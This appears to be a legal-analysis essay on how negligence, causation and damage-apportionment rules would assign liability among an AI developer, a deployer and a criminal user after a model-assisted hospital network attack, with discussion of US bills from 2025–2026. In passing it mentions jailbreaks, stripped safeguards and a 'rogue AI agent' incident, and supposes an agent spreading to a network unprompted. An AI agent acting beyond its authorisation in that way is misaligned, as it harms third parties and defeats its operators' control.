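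A defendant is liable for negligence only if it owed the victim a duty of care. Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts increasingly treat this duty as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, so most defendants do not dispute it. But people usually have no duty to stop others from doing harm. Choi notes exceptions, such as when the defendant had custody of the wrongdoer or actively made the danger worse.

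Under section 302B of the Restatement (Second), which covers the second exception, an act can be negligent if the person doing it should realise that it creates an unreasonable risk of harm through somebody else's conduct, even criminal conduct. The comments limit this to defendants who have a special responsibility to the victim, or whose own actions have exposed the victim to a recognisably high risk of crime. D and P have no special relationship with the patients. However, D sold access to a model that can attack networks, and P trained it further for that purpose, so the patients can argue that these actions put them in danger.

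Courts sometimes still rule that no duty exists even when the harm was foreseeable. Such a ruling defeats a whole category of claims before a jury considers how careful the defendant was. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that employers had no duty to keep workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families, largely because of the wider consequences of allowing such claims. Ramakrishnan also cites the Restatement (Third), which reports that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Its comments say judges should review claims of this kind against ordinary businesses, including car dealers and gun shops, before sending them to juries.

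D and P would like courts to treat them as car dealers. Two Florida cases suggest how the argument might go.

### Stolen anthrax and a stolen gun

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to people in Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, who worked at American Media in Boca Raton, inhaled the bacteria and died. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation, alleging that poor security had allowed the anthrax to leave one of their laboratories. According to her complaint, samples had been missing from an army laboratory as early as 1992. The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal.

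The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court handling the case, asked Florida's Supreme Court whether a laboratory working with materials like anthrax must take reasonable care to protect the public from their theft and release. In *United States of America v. Stevens*, Justice Anstead (2008) answered yes. Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must act with reasonable care, and the duty grows with the risk. The court held that the government had chosen to work with anthrax and had created a new danger by failing to secure it, rejecting the government's argument that its poor security was a mere failure to act.

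The ruling only allowed the case to continue. The court assumed that the allegations were true and left open whether the laboratories' carelessness was a close enough cause of the death. The government later argued that it was not, pointing out that Stevens was the first person in American history to be maliciously killed with a pathogen. A developer could make a similar argument after the first AI-assisted attack of a particular kind. The argument would be less convincing if the developer had already published a threshold describing that kind of attack.

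Three years earlier, a Florida appeal court had reached a very different result for a gun distributor, Valor. A student had taken a handgun from his grandfather's bedroom and killed his teacher, Barry Grunow. Valor had lawfully sold the gun to a licensed dealer eleven years before the killing. Grunow's widow argued that Valor should have supplied the gun with a lock or lock box. The jury found that the gun was not defective but that Valor had been negligent in supplying it without feasible safety measures, and assigned Valor 5% of the fault.

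In *Grunow v. Valor Corporation of Florida* (2005), Judge Polen held that Valor had no duty of care in distributing a gun that worked properly. Courts had previously held that distributors did not have to prevent sales to people likely to commit crimes. He thought it would be illogical to make Valor prevent the same crimes indirectly by adding a lock.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile because Polen held that foreseeability could not create a duty, whereas Anstead made foreseeable risk the test for a duty. Florida's Supreme Court has the greater authority, but the facts also differed. The laboratories had allegedly lost something they were supposed to keep locked up, while Valor had sold an ordinary product that passed through several owners.

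If thieves steal D's weights and use them to attack the hospital, *Stevens* is a close precedent for the patients. If D sells access openly, it will cite *Grunow*, but a hosted model, unlike Valor's gun, never leaves D's control. Courts could test this distinction in the suits over the shooting at Florida State University if Florida law governs them, because those suits also concern a hosted system and a user's crime.

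### Choosing the customer

Some claims, such as negligent entrustment, depend on who received the dangerous thing. A supplier is liable for giving something to a person it knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend, where the lender cannot use the fact that most drivers are sober as a defense.

A seller who breaks the law on who may buy a product can also be liable. *Grunow* distinguished an earlier Florida case, *K-Mart v. Keller* (1983), in which a shop was liable after selling a gun to a man whom federal law barred from buying one.

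The patients could use this reasoning against P if P had reason to distrust U, for example because U gave a false company name or P had already banned U under another account. Negligent entrustment developed around physical things, so P might object that it only sold a service, but the same facts would still support an ordinary negligence claim. Against D, the patients would have to show what D knew about P. If P had looked like a competent security company, D's position would resemble that of the developer in Ramakrishnan's university example, who had no reason to expect careless fine-tuning.

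### When the crime is the risk

Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime committed after a defendant's breach of duty as a superseding cause, which would relieve both D and P of liability for U's attack. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), however, even a criminal act does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent.

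P should check who owns a network so that people do not use its service to break into somebody else's. If skipping the check was careless because it risked such a break-in, the fact that U committed one does not excuse P from liability. The result might differ if U had used the stolen hospital records to find a nurse's home and assaulted her there. The missing check would have helped U find her, but a court could well decide that the assault was outside the risk that made skipping the check careless.

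Courts can also disagree about how foreseeable a crime was. In *Everett v. Carter* (1986), another Florida case that *Grunow* cites, a dealer delivered a handgun in breach of a federal ban on sales to people under 21. Six weeks later, somebody used it to kill someone. The court held that the killing was not reasonably foreseeable and broke the chain of causation.

Choi expects AI developers to argue that malicious prompts are unforeseeable, but notes that courts have sometimes found hijacking foreseeable in other settings. He thinks developers have a better argument when someone else's retraining has greatly changed the model's behavior. That argument would help D if P had secretly removed the model's safeguards, but much less if P had told D that it was fine-tuning the model to break into networks.

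### Who should pay for misuse?

In a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that companies should be liable only for products they build for particular customers, not for the base model. In the hospital case, his view would mean that D owes nothing, though P could be liable for its service and U for the attack.

This rule makes sense if the only mistake was P's failure to check who owned the network. It works less well if D left out a cheap safeguard that only D could have built, because D would have no legal reason to add it. The rule also makes D's liability depend on whether there is a P. If U had jailbroken D's own chatbot, D would presumably be liable as the provider of an application, even though the flaw in the model was the same.

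A much stricter proposal would make the seller pay whatever damages the wrongdoer cannot. For example, someone who goes on a shooting spree soon owes more than they can pay, so the gun's maker or seller would cover the rest. If U owed $50 million and had $200,000, U would pay that and the companies would owe the remaining $49.8 million. The victims would be much more likely to recover their losses, and the companies would have a reason to investigate their customers and buy insurance.

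But this proposal would impose strict liability for misuse, since a company that made every sensible check would owe as much as one that made none. Deliberate misuse is also harder to prevent than accidents, because a better design can stop thousands of people from making the same mistake, but an attacker will look for a way round it. The proposal also does not specify which seller should pay. D, P, the cloud provider and the maker of U's laptop all supplied something that U needed, and the hospital might have been able to stop the attack most cheaply by updating its software.

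Ramakrishnan thinks exempting developers altogether is indefensible, but he would limit their duty in many situations. He doubts that a developer should be liable just because its model taught a future hacker to code or helped a criminal send malicious e-mails more quickly. But even for ordinary information, he would not give complete immunity to a developer that failed to install readily available monitoring. He would let judges dismiss weak claims early, so that the threat of a trial does not push developers into withholding useful abilities.

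Under this approach, D in the hospital case would probably owe no duty merely because its model can explain how networks work, but it would have to take reasonable precautions when it helps run a service that attacks live networks. This seems the most workable of the three approaches because it ties liability to precautions a company could have taken. The drawback is that Ramakrishnan does not say exactly where the limits are, so companies would have to learn them from court decisions.

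### What D and P can see and control

P deals directly with U, so it is in the best position to check U's story. It knows the name on the account, the payment details and the target. It could ask U to prove control of the network by placing a code on one of the network's servers, and it could watch the test as it runs. If U had claimed to own a chain of shoe shops and the service started opening patient records, a careful P would have stopped the test.

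D sees requests coming from P's account. U's requests might look normal because P's honest customers also ask the service to break into networks. The patients would do better to focus on how D supervised P. They could examine whether D asked how P verified network ownership or required such checks in their contract, and whether D noticed if P's fine-tuning was removing safeguards.

Ramakrishnan writes that developers of hosted models can use software and human reviewers to look for suspicious requests, verify the identity of people who want access to certain abilities, and watch for jailbreaks and dangerous fine-tuning. All of these precautions can fail. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. A successful jailbreak therefore does not prove that D was careless.

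Courts will compare D and P with other companies, but Choi notes that following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is careless. The law also does not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use. He suggests that courts might instead apply the standard they use for doctors, who are liable if they depart from an established professional custom. Identity checks could matter under either standard. OpenAI introduced them for some high-risk cybersecurity work in February 2026, which makes it harder for D to argue that, like a car dealer, it should not have to check anything about its customers.

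Both companies would be in a much weaker position once they knew about the attack. Suppose the hospital reported it to them on Monday, but P's service kept running until Wednesday. P could have closed U's account, and D could have cut off P. For patients injured on Tuesday or Wednesday, the dispute would be about why neither company acted.

### After D publishes the weights

If D had published its model's weights, it could not have screened U, monitored the attack or withdrawn the model, so any carelessness by D would have to come before release. P could still take those three steps within its own service, but nobody could if U ran a copy at home.

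D could hardly say that misuse was unforeseeable. According to Ramakrishnan, someone with modest technical skill can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and research into tamper-resistant safeguards has not yet succeeded. Users can also make a model more capable with a little fine-tuning or better software around it. D should therefore have tested the model's capabilities after such changes, because it could not recall the weights once it had released them.

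D would argue that publication was reasonable despite the risk. Open weights let independent researchers study how a model works and let defenders use it without depending on one company. The US government's cybersecurity agency wrote in 2024 that security experts generally thought the benefits of publishing security tools outweighed the harms. This argument is respectable, but it concerned ordinary security tools and came well before models could break through a simulated company network on their own. A court might also ask whether D could have kept much of the benefit by giving hospitals and other vulnerable organisations access before publication, so that they could repair their systems.

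### Would U have succeeded anyway?

A careless defendant is liable only if its carelessness caused the injury. Under the but-for test, a court asks what would have happened if D and P had taken reasonable care. If U was an experienced hacker who could have broken in without help, the missing ownership check may have made no difference. The patients have a better case if U was a novice.

Testing different models on a copy of the hospital's network could show whether U needed one as capable as D's. In a similar simulation, the AI Security Institute found a clear gap between the two Astra models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

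D and P might reply that U would otherwise have used a rival's model. If the rival was careless too, the but-for test taken literally would excuse the companies behind whichever model U chose, because they could say that U would have used the other one. Courts make an exception when two causes operate together and each is enough to cause the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. That exception does not quite fit here, since the rival's model played no part in the harm to the hospital. A court might still refuse to let one careless company escape liability by blaming another. P would have a stronger argument if U could easily have downloaded an equally capable model that somebody had released with reasonable care.

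The patients must also prove that what the defendant did wrong caused their injury, and showing that U used the model is not enough. Suppose D carelessly skipped a safety test. The patients must show that the test would have revealed the weakness, that D would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have stopped U. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 80% and 70%, each given the one before, the chance of all three would be about 45%. The patients would lose, because they have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. Weil treats this difficulty as a reason for strict liability.

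### What a trial with 153 novices can prove

After a biological attack, the parties might cite experiments on how much AI helps people with little training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

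Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. A developer could cite this result to argue that an attacker did not need its model.

However, the trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% in the other group, and people with AI generally got further through the procedures. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

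In cases about toxic chemicals, courts often use this kind of ratio to decide whether exposure probably caused a disease. If AI makes success *r* times as likely, and never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the share of successes that depended on AI is 1 − 1/*r*. That share is more than half only when *r* is above 2. With a ratio of 1.42, it would be about 30%, so victims with no other evidence would lose. At the top of the range, it would be about 62%.

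These figures describe a group of novices, but a court has to decide what happened in one criminal's case. The attacker's messages could be much better evidence. They might show that a model solved a problem that had held up the work for weeks, or that the attacker ignored its advice and learned from videos. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is also weak evidence about newer models. Its participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and used models without safety classifiers, so a real attacker could face obstacles that they did not.

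The bacteriophage exercise with Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is more recent, but it relied on participants' own estimates of how they would have done without the model. Those estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it.

### How courts relax the proof

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil overstates the problem of proving causation, because courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of negligence is strong. His main example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Her family had to show that the excessive dose caused the disease, since she might have become ill on a normal dose.

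Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and "a mishap of that very sort did happen", a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In the hospital case, skipping the ownership check increases the chance that somebody will attack another person's network, as U did. Under this rule, the patients could take their claim against P to a jury. P could still present evidence that U would have succeeded anyway.

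The rule helps less if D's mistake was skipping a general safety test, because it is less clear which accidents the test would have prevented. Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that Calabresi's version may be unusually favourable to plaintiffs, although he finds milder versions throughout negligence law.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women sue several makers of the pregnancy drug DES even though they could not prove whose pills their mothers had taken. Victims of an attack that used an unidentified AI model might ask for the same treatment. But the companies all made DES to the same formula, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so it would be harder to justify making every developer pay.

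Logs from a hosted model often avoid this problem. D's logs might show that P's account sent requests about the hospital's network minutes before each stage of the attack, and P's logs could then identify U. The logs could also help the defendants, for example by showing that U already had a working way into the network and used the service only to write a report. If U ran an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators may have no logs unless they find the computer.

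Ramakrishnan points out that developers have a reason to publish a model's weights, the riskier form of release, because victims will then find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. He thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a developer that publishes dangerous weights without a good reason is more likely to be found careless. That is little help to victims who cannot show that the attacker used those weights.

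A hosted developer or deployer might also try to avoid liability by keeping no logs. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) suggests this could backfire. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. If reasonable care required P to monitor its service and P kept no records, the patients could ask a court to make P prove that monitoring would not have stopped U.

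## Dividing the damages among developer, deployer and user

Suppose the patients prove that D, P and U are all liable. The patients' damages are $50 million, and the jury assigns 20% of the responsibility to D, 30% to P and 50% to U. U has no money, P can pay only $6 million, and D can pay the whole sum. The patients could receive from $16 million to $50 million, depending on how their state divides damages among defendants.

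### How a jury sets the percentages

A court first separates any harm that only some of the defendants caused. If D's only mistake was leaving P connected after the hospital reported the attack on Monday, D owes nothing for injuries that happened before the report. If the injuries can't be separated this way, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility for them. Under section 8 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability (2000), the jury considers how each party behaved, including what the party knew and intended, and how strongly that behavior was causally connected to the harm.

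U intended the attack, so it seems natural to give U a large share. The AI agent gets no share, because nobody can sue it. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. If the agent had spread to the hospital without anyone telling it to, the jury would have to divide all the damages among the people and companies behind it.

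### Four ways to divide $50 million

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share: $10 million for D, $15 million for P and $25 million for U. D pays in full, P pays $6 million and U pays nothing, so the patients receive $16 million. They bear the other $34 million, which is the $9 million that P cannot pay plus U's entire share.

Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the whole $50 million from any defendant, but no more than that in total. P pays its $6 million and D pays the remaining $44 million, so the patients are paid in full. D therefore pays 88% of the damages, although it bears 20% of the responsibility. Its payment covers its own $10 million share, the unpaid $9 million of P's share and U's $25 million share.

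Some states use reallocation, which spreads an unpaid share over the other parties in proportion to their percentages. The court would first divide U's $25 million between D and P in the ratio 2:3, adding $10 million to D's share and $15 million to P's. P would then owe $30 million but have only $6 million, so the remaining $24 million would move to D, which would again pay $44 million.

Reallocation gives a different result from joint and several liability when the claimant was also at fault. Suppose the hospital sues for $10 million of destroyed equipment. The jury assigns the hospital 20% because it had not installed security updates, and assigns D 20%, P 10% and U 50%. If D and P can pay but U cannot, the hospital recovers $3 million under several liability and $8 million under joint and several liability. With reallocation, the court splits U's unpaid $5 million among the hospital, D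 and P in the ratio 2:2:1, so the hospital recovers $6 million.

Under Section 14 of the same Restatement, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional tort is jointly and severally liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Without this rule, a company that was only severally liable would owe less for failing to guard against a more shocking crime, because the criminal's percentage of responsibility would likely be larger.

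Suppose section 14 applies to both companies in a state that otherwise uses several liability. D is liable for its own $10 million plus U's $25 million, and P is liable for its own $15 million plus the same $25 million, which the patients can collect only once. P's $6 million goes towards its own share. D pays $35 million, so the patients receive $41 million. They do not recover the other $9 million of P's share, because section 14 makes D liable for U's share but not for P's.

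| Rule | D pays | P pays | U pays | Patients receive | Patients' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10m | $6m | $0 | $16m | $34m |
| Several liability with section 14 | $35m | $6m | $0 | $41m | $9m |
| Reallocation | $44m | $6m | $0 | $50m | $0 |
| Joint and several liability | $44m | $6m | $0 | $50m | $0 |

The section 14 figure depends on how the court credits P's $6 million payment. If it counted towards U's share, D would owe only the remaining $19 million of that share plus its own $10 million, and the patients would receive $35 million in total.

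The outcome depends even more on what D did wrong. P skipped a check meant to stop attacks on other people's networks, so it clearly failed to guard against the specific risk. The same is true of D if it sold a hacking model without a filter for unauthorised attacks. But if D's fault was a general failure to test its model, D could argue that section 14 does not apply to it and that it owes only $10 million. P would still be liable for $40 million but could pay only $6 million, so the patients would again recover only $16 million. Section 14 might not apply to a product liability verdict either, since a jury can find a model defective without finding that D failed to protect anybody from a crime.

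States have mostly set these rules by statute, and the rules differ. Since voters approved Proposition 51 in 1986, California has applied joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering. If $30 million of the patients' damages were economic and $20 million were for pain and suffering, D would be liable for the $30 million and for 20% of the rest, or $34 million in all. P's $6 million would exactly cover its own share of the pain and suffering. The patients would receive $40 million but not U's $10 million share.

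Some courts do not let a careless defendant reduce its share of the damages by blaming a criminal. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court refused to assign any fault to a gunman who had shot a customer in a shop's car park. If a court took this approach and kept the 2:3 ratio between D and P, D would owe $20 million and P $30 million. Even under several liability, the patients would receive $26 million. Florida's legislature has since changed this rule for suits against property owners, but neither D nor P is liable as a property owner.

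### Recovering the money from each other

A defendant who has paid more than its share can sue the other liable parties for the excess, which is called a claim for contribution. After paying $44 million under joint and several liability, D could claim $9 million from P and $25 million from U. Both claims are worthless here because neither P nor U has any money. Joint and several liability therefore makes D, rather than the patients, bear the risk that a defendant cannot pay.

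If P had plenty of money, the patients could still choose to collect the full $50 million from D. D would then recover P's $15 million share from P, and a court could also divide U's unpaid $25 million between D and P in the ratio 2:3, which would leave D bearing $20 million and P $30 million.

Supply contracts often contain an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses, and this changes the final division. If P had promised to cover all claims arising from its service, D could pass the whole $50 million on to P, provided that state law allowed D to shift the cost of its own carelessness. The patients would still receive $50 million, because they never signed the contract and D and P cannot bargain away their claims.

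P's promise to cover D's $44 million is worth nothing if P has only $6 million and has already paid it to the patients, which is when D needs the promise most. If P can pay, the clause weakens D's reason to make its model safer, because P will pay for D's mistakes. The clause could still be a sensible bargain if P controls most of the risk. P is better placed than D to check who owns a network, and P could ask for a lower price in return for the promise.

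Many customers have little room to negotiate these terms. Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms may decide a dispute between the provider and its customer, but they do not stop an injured third party from suing the provider.

A settlement with P could cost the patients money. If they settled for P's $6 million before trial, some states would deduct it from the $50 million, leaving D liable for up to $44 million. The Restatement instead deducts P's whole 30% share, so D would owe at most $35 million and the patients would have given up $9 million. They should find out which rule applies before they settle with the defendant that has the least money.

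### When the deployer cannot pay

Joint and several liability looks unfair to D because D has to pay more when P is poor and U has committed a crime. The usual defence is that each defendant's wrongdoing was a cause of the entire injury, so it is fairer for any of them to cover the shortfall than to leave it with an innocent patient. Joint and several liability also affects how careful the companies are before any injury occurs.

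In the earlier example, a $1 million check on network ownership was clearly worth having, because it cut the yearly chance of a hospital attack from 6% to 1%. Under several liability, P cannot lose more than the $6 million it has, so without the check it expects to pay at most $360,000 a year in damages. Even if it could pay its full $15 million share, it would expect to pay $900,000. D expects to pay $600,000. These amounts are all less than the check costs, so neither company has enough at stake to buy it on its own.

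Under joint and several liability, D expects to pay $2.64 million a year without the check and at most $440,000 with it. D therefore gains by paying for the check or by refusing to license the model to P without it. Section 14 has a similar effect, since the check reduces D's expected payments under it from $2.1 million to at most $350,000. This incentive is the best argument for making developers liable for more than their own percentage shares, though it works only if D can influence what P does.

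The drawback is that D would have to worry about its customers' finances as well as their conduct. A start-up with $6 million would be a riskier customer than a bank that had the same product and took the same precautions. D might charge the start-up more or turn it away.

Requiring deployers to carry insurance would reduce this problem. If P had to carry $15 million of cover, the patients would receive $25 million under several liability. With section 14, they would receive the full $50 million, because P's insurer would fill the $9 million gap. Insurance can also restore P's incentive to be careful. Suppose P bought $40 million of cover, enough for its full liability under section 14. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $2.4 million a year without the ownership check and $400,000 with it, so the check would save P more than it costs.

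An insurer can offer that discount only if it can estimate the risk and verify that P makes the check. It has few past claims from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophic AI attack. Requiring U to carry insurance would not help much either, because liability policies generally exclude harm that the insured person causes on purpose.

### Channelling liability to one company

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a panel discussion in Washington considered a compulsory insurance scheme for AI modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Nuclear law also has a simple way to deal with several defendants, which lawyers call channelling: it makes one of them responsible for everything. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of Western Europe, victims of a nuclear accident generally have to sue the plant's operator, even if a supplier's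 faulty part caused the accident. The Price-Anderson Act reaches much the same result through insurance, because the operator's cover also protects its suppliers.

Channelling is attractive for AI mainly because victims would know whom to sue. They would not have to find out whether D's filters or P's fine-tuning had failed, and one company could buy a single large policy instead of every company in the chain insuring against the same accident. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility. But she thinks companies that host or deploy models may also deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Strict channelling would rule out dividing liability this way.

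D most resembles the company that supplied the reactor, and P resembles the operator. Copying the nuclear rule literally would therefore channel all liability to P, with the perverse result of freeing D and leaving the patients with $6 million. A legislature could channel liability to D instead, which would bring the patients the full $50 million. P would then have little reason to check who owned a network, unless D could recover money from P afterwards.

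Nuclear plants are also few and stay in one place, and a licensed operator controls each site. A model may run inside thousands of services its developer has never inspected, and a developer that publishes its weights may not know where the copies are. Channelling seems most workable for a model the developer hosts, and for a short list of extreme capabilities, with a right for the developer to recover from careless deployers. That rule would be much narrower than the nuclear one, and the right to recover would bring back some of the disputes over fault that channelling is supposed to avoid.

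### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would create a federal claim for harm from AI systems and give developers and deployers separate duties.

A developer would be liable for carelessness in design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, and for supplying it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability for a defective product would be strict and would cover foreseeable misuse. As long as the developer can be sued and can pay, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. The bill's definition of a deployer includes people who use AI for their own purposes, so U would be liable for intentional misuse.

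A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. If D knew that P was fine-tuning the model to test networks, P's modification would not be substantial. The court would then have to dismiss P from the case if D was also a defendant and could pay, even though P's missing check might have been the main cause of the attack.

The patients could try to avoid this by suing P as a developer. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs or produces an AI system, and P designed the security service. If P counts as a developer, it would owe a duty of care in designing the service, and the rule on dismissing deployers should not protect it. So the outcome may depend on whether a court treats D's model or P's finished service as the product that caused the harm.

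If P had secretly removed the safeguards, it would be liable for a substantial modification. D would escape strict liability only if that modification was the sole cause of the harm, which is hard to show when U's attack also relied on abilities D had built.

The clause on joint fault contains a contradiction. Where both the developer and the deployer contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole harm, while several liability covers only a party's own portion. The patients would again be limited to $16 million if a court gave priority to the word "portion", but could recover $50 million if it gave priority to "jointly and severally". Congress would have to fix this before the bill could determine how damages are divided in the hospital case.

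The bill deals more clearly with a developer that cannot pay. If D is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the patients can hold P liable to the same extent as D, and P can then seek reimbursement from D. This protects victims of a foreign developer, but it could ruin a small deployer that had done nothing wrong. The right to reimbursement would be worth little if D were bankrupt.

Developers also could not use contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably. The bill does not ban every indemnity, so D and P would probably litigate whether a particular clause was unreasonable.

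### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a draft law for American states, is considerably tougher on developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in July 2026. The draft's definition of a frontier model works as a kind of capability limit, because it covers models that could kill people or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure if they operated without meaningful human control.

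Section 5 makes the developer of such a model its manufacturer unless the developer proves that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm (a cause close enough for the law to count). Because the developer bears the burden of proof, D would remain the manufacturer if tests on P's fine-tuned model could not show whether D's original would also have attacked the hospital.

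The definition of substantial alteration is narrow. It excludes routine fine-tuning, uses that fit the developer's documentation, and changes the developer knew or should have known the release would make possible. P's authorised fine-tuning would not count as substantial alteration. If one company built the base model and another materially increased its capabilities, both could be manufacturers.

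Section 6 makes the developers, distributors and deployers of a defective model jointly and severally liable if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. Under this rule, D would pay $44 million in the hospital case. The section also lets a defendant seek contribution from the others, which it would need only if it may have to pay more than its share. D might object that the section makes each party liable only "to the extent" that it caused the harm, but the right to contribution makes that reading unconvincing.

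The patients would first have to prove that D's model was defective. The bill lists factors for a court to consider, including the developer's testing and record-keeping. If the only fault was P's failure to check who owned the network, section 6 might not apply to D.

When dividing the loss among defendants, a court would consider how much each one contributed to causing the harm, how much its decisions contributed to the defect, what information it had about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. D would probably have known the most about the model, while P was closer to the attack. These factors are more specific than those in section 8 of the Restatement, but a jury would still have to turn them into percentages.

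Section 6 also voids any promise to indemnify the developer for liability under the bill. P's promise to cover D's losses would be unenforceable, but D's promise to cover P's would stand. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use their contracts to shift liability onto companies that can do little to test or improve the model. D could still claim P's share through contribution, and it could charge risky customers more or require them to carry insurance. If the contract required P to buy insurance that protected D, however, a court would have to decide whether that requirement was effectively an indemnity.

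The one-sided ban makes sense when a large developer supplies a small company, but less so when a small developer supplies a multinational with its own security experts. In that case, the two parties might reasonably agree that the deployer should carry the risk.

### The Senate hearing and what followed

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, prompted largely by the attack on Hugging Face. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) described a bipartisan push to hold both the makers and the users of advanced models liable under civil and criminal law. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said AI developers should face the same product liability standards as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

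The legislation Hawley outlined that week was milder in one respect. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wanted companies to be liable for recklessly designing agents and users to be liable for recklessly deploying them. Recklessness is harder to prove than a defect or ordinary carelessness because it generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

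The next day, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make an operator liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

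The developer's standard ties liability directly to a dangerous capability. A company that had announced that its model met a threshold for cyberattacks could hardly deny knowing about the capability, so the dispute would be about its safeguards. In the hospital case, D would be liable if its filters were unreasonably weak, while P's liability might depend on whether it was reckless to run an attack service without ownership checks. A court could use these standards to decide who is liable, but it would still need a rule for dividing the $50 million.

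Other proposals followed within days. On 7 October, Wu (2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The patients are third parties in this sense because they never used the service. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

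The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and their plans for AI legislation include company liability, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Bills from the current Congress lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first, and would then have to be reintroduced. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster.

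National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill that would make anyone who creates, distributes or provides a chatbot strictly liable for injuries to its users. A shop with a customer service bot could be liable under this bill, though it would normally escape liability under the AI LEAD Act if the developer could pay. The bill would not help the hospital's patients, because it covers only injuries to users.

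### Objections from deployers, open-weight developers and industry

Small deployers have reason to worry about almost every version of these rules. If a law makes them liable for a model they cannot inspect, one lawsuit could bankrupt them. If it makes developers liable instead, developers may restrict what small companies can do with their models. Williams and colleagues raise both concerns about regulation, where rules for downstream companies can burden smaller ones disproportionately and rules for upstream companies may make those companies too restrictive. Liability should have the same effects, since a developer facing a $44 million bill has reason to be selective about its customers.

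A sensible compromise would keep deployers liable for what they control, such as checking who owns a network, but not for hidden flaws in the model. The dismissal rule in the AI LEAD Act comes close to this, but it could also release a deployer whose own carelessness contributed to the harm.

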